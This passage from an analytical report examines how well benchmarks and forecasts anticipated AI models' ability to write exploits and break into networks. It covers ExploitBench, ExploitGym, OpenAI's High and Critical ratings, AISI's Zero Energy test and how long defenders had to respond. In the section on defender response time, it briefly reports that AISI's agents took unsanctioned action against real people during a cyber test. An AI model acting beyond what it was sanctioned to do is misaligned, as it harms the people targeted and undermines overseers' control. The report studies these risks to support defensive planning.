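How abrupt the change looks in later benchmarks depends on their design. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) discusses two benchmarks developed by outside researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, divides the work on each of 41 browser flaws into 16 separately scored abilities. All the models could trigger the flaws, and those since Opus 4.6 got somewhat further, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the next security barrier. It achieved complete success on 21 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw under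 the same conditions, although one succeeded on two with its own special software. Cheng and colleagues call such a barrier a capability cliff.

ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in a wider range of software and leaves some defences switched off. Opus 4.6 succeeded using the intended flaw 15 times (1.7%), and Mythos Preview did so 157 times (17.5%). The increase was large, but the starting rate was high enough for evaluators to measure. A model with a 1.7% success rate would score zero on a set of 41 flaws about half the time. The sudden jump on ExploitBench may therefore partly reflect its small size, although its stronger defences also made it harder.

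Forecasters could not have used either benchmark in March. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. This is a consequential example of the problem of metrics found in hindsight.

Anthropic had an older measure that tracked harm more directly, which was how much simulated money models could steal by exploiting smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital currency. The total had doubled about every 1.1 months among models before Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers expected the trend to level off eventually, but from Opus 4.5 onwards the doubling time fell to 0.7 months. Over six months, the total would grow 44-fold at the first rate and 380-fold at the second. Even this measure can jump sharply, because the updated test contains only 12 exploits. Mythos Preview led the next model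 by $15 million largely because it was the only one to succeed at all 12.

### From "High" to "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety rules use two levels for dangerous cyber abilities. Roughly, a model at "High" removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, while one at "Critical" can attack well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and did so as a precaution, according to the system card of 5 February 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

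The gap of about seven months can be seen as useful lead time only in hindsight. Defenders could learn from the High rating that the risk had grown, but not when the next level would arrive. The scale has only two levels, with no readings in between, so outsiders could not tell how quickly successive models were approaching Critical. The first specific public warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI gave Astra that rating 25 days later and began giving selected customers access to it two days after that.

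Within those weeks, according to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. It later limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. Hospitals and power companies needed much longer than 25 days to prepare, so the important question for them was how long those restrictions would hold and when other developers would catch up.

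AISI published its own results for Astra on 1 December, three months after OpenAI's rating. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI found the results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A test that AISI expected to last

Those results came from Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the agent to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

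The prediction failed the first time AISI used the test. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model tested, had failed every attempt (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Eleven successes without a failure imply a true success rate of at least 76%, at 95% confidence.

This is close to the one-step jump from completely incapable to reliable that Shah and colleagues said their safety strategy could not tolerate. It is only one task, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have been close to succeeding. But the task was long and complex, the sort that Shah and colleagues expected to require reliability in many skills, and it was in a domain where reliability is dangerous.

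AISI's forecast is partly excusable because the models faced an easier test than the one AISI had in mind. Help Net Security explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, no human defenders responded, and the software lacked security fixes from September onwards. However, AISI regards its findings as a minimum, since better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

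Early warning is also harder without a weak path. On The Last Ones, AISI could measure how far an agent had got along a known route. In a realistic network, as in Højmark and colleagues' tests of milestones, the agent may take a route nobody planned. AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

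Once a model succeeds every time, evaluators can still track how much time and money it needs. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, over 60% less of each. Evaluators can use these figures to estimate how many attackers could afford to use the ability and how quickly defenders would have to react, but not to predict that the ability is coming.

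Broader forecasts held up better. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not keep pace. By December 2026 its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The NCSC's forecast got the direction right but gave no date for any particular ability, so it was less likely to be proved wrong than AISI's but also less useful.

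Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI, too. Parry and colleagues surveyed experts and superforecasters, who expected models to help beginners in the laboratory far more than the models did. Forecasters made the opposite error on cyber, so they cannot correct both errors by moving every date earlier.

### Did defenders have enough time?

An incident at AISI is one example of how long a response takes. After its agents took unsanctioned action against real people during a cyber test, AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations, then tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute reported the incident in August and could resume most testing around 1 October.

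Repairing other people's software takes longer. After about a month of testing, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Professional reviewers were checking the most serious reports by hand before Anthropic passed them on. The company promised to publish details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it, which gives the maintainer up to that long to fix it first.

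The table puts these response times beside the lead times, from shortest to longest.

| Interval | Kind | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical, to the rating | Warning | 25 days |
| AISI's first round of security improvements | Response | 1 to 2 months |
| Opus 4.6's release to the first complete 32-step attack | Warning | 2 months |
| Anthropic's deadline for publishing a reported flaw | Response | 4.5 months |
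| AISI's construction of Zero Energy | Response | 5 months |
| OpenAI's first High model to its first Critical one | Warning | 7 months |
| Anthropic's new method for finding jailbreaks | Response | 7.5 months |
| First expert-level cyber successes to the first complete 32-step attack | Warning | up to 12 months |

The warnings based on the nearest precursors were more specific but left time only for measures that a single organisation could take. The longest warning, from the expert-level tasks, would have left time for every response in the table, but it was the least specific because nobody in April 2025 had a tested way to convert success on short challenges into a date for a complete attack. A defender who needed six months to respond therefore had to act on that warning despite its vagueness.

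Restricting access to a model can give defenders more time after an ability arrives. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to companies and open-source developers responsible for important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models that capable to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By then GPT-5.5 was doing about as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, so the length of the head start also depended on OpenAI's precautions.

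Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set a firmer limit on warning time because no developer can restrict them after release. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that they lag behind the best models by four to six months, and expected them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. This may be the most useful forecast for ordinary organisations, because it starts from an ability that evaluators have already observed and does not require anyone to predict when a model will first succeed. But a lag of four to six months leaves little time, since one software maintainer may need 135 days to fix one flaw, and users then have to install the fix.

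Because so little time remains, the NCSC tells organisations to install security fixes within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Installing fixes quickly protects against attacks on known flaws only if someone has already written the fix.

### The cost of acting too early

A forecaster who wants longer warnings has to accept more false alarms. The calculation from Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would have produced a mild false alarm, since it implied that the model could already complete the attack. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High before it had proof. In both cases, stronger abilities followed within months, so the early alarms look sensible. These cases are weak evidence about alarms in general, because progress in 2026 was unusually fast and would have made almost any early cyber warning look good.

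The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how much the response costs relative to the loss it prevents. Suppose a company can spend $1 million now to avoid a $10 million loss if a dangerous model arrives within the year. The spending is worthwhile whenever the chance of arrival exceeds 10%, so the company could act on warnings that are wrong up to nine times in ten. If the same protection costs $6 million, the company should act only when the chance exceeds 60%.

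Many of the NCSC's recommendations are among the less demanding precautions. Taking unnecessary systems off the internet, keeping tested backups and protecting administrators' accounts also help against human attackers, so the effort isn't wasted if AI progress slows. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, only more urgent. Withholding a model or pausing its training is a bigger sacrifice, and much of it is wasted if the danger doesn't appear. It also delays defenders, who can use the same model to find and fix flaws.

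A developer could therefore respond to an early, uncertain signal, such as rising step counts, by starting the less demanding measures and scheduling more frequent tests with larger budgets. It could reserve the more demanding measures for stronger evidence, such as a few complete successes in hundreds of attempts. Judging by the 2026 record, that evidence may come only a month or two before the ability becomes reliable, so the developer would need to prepare those measures in advance.
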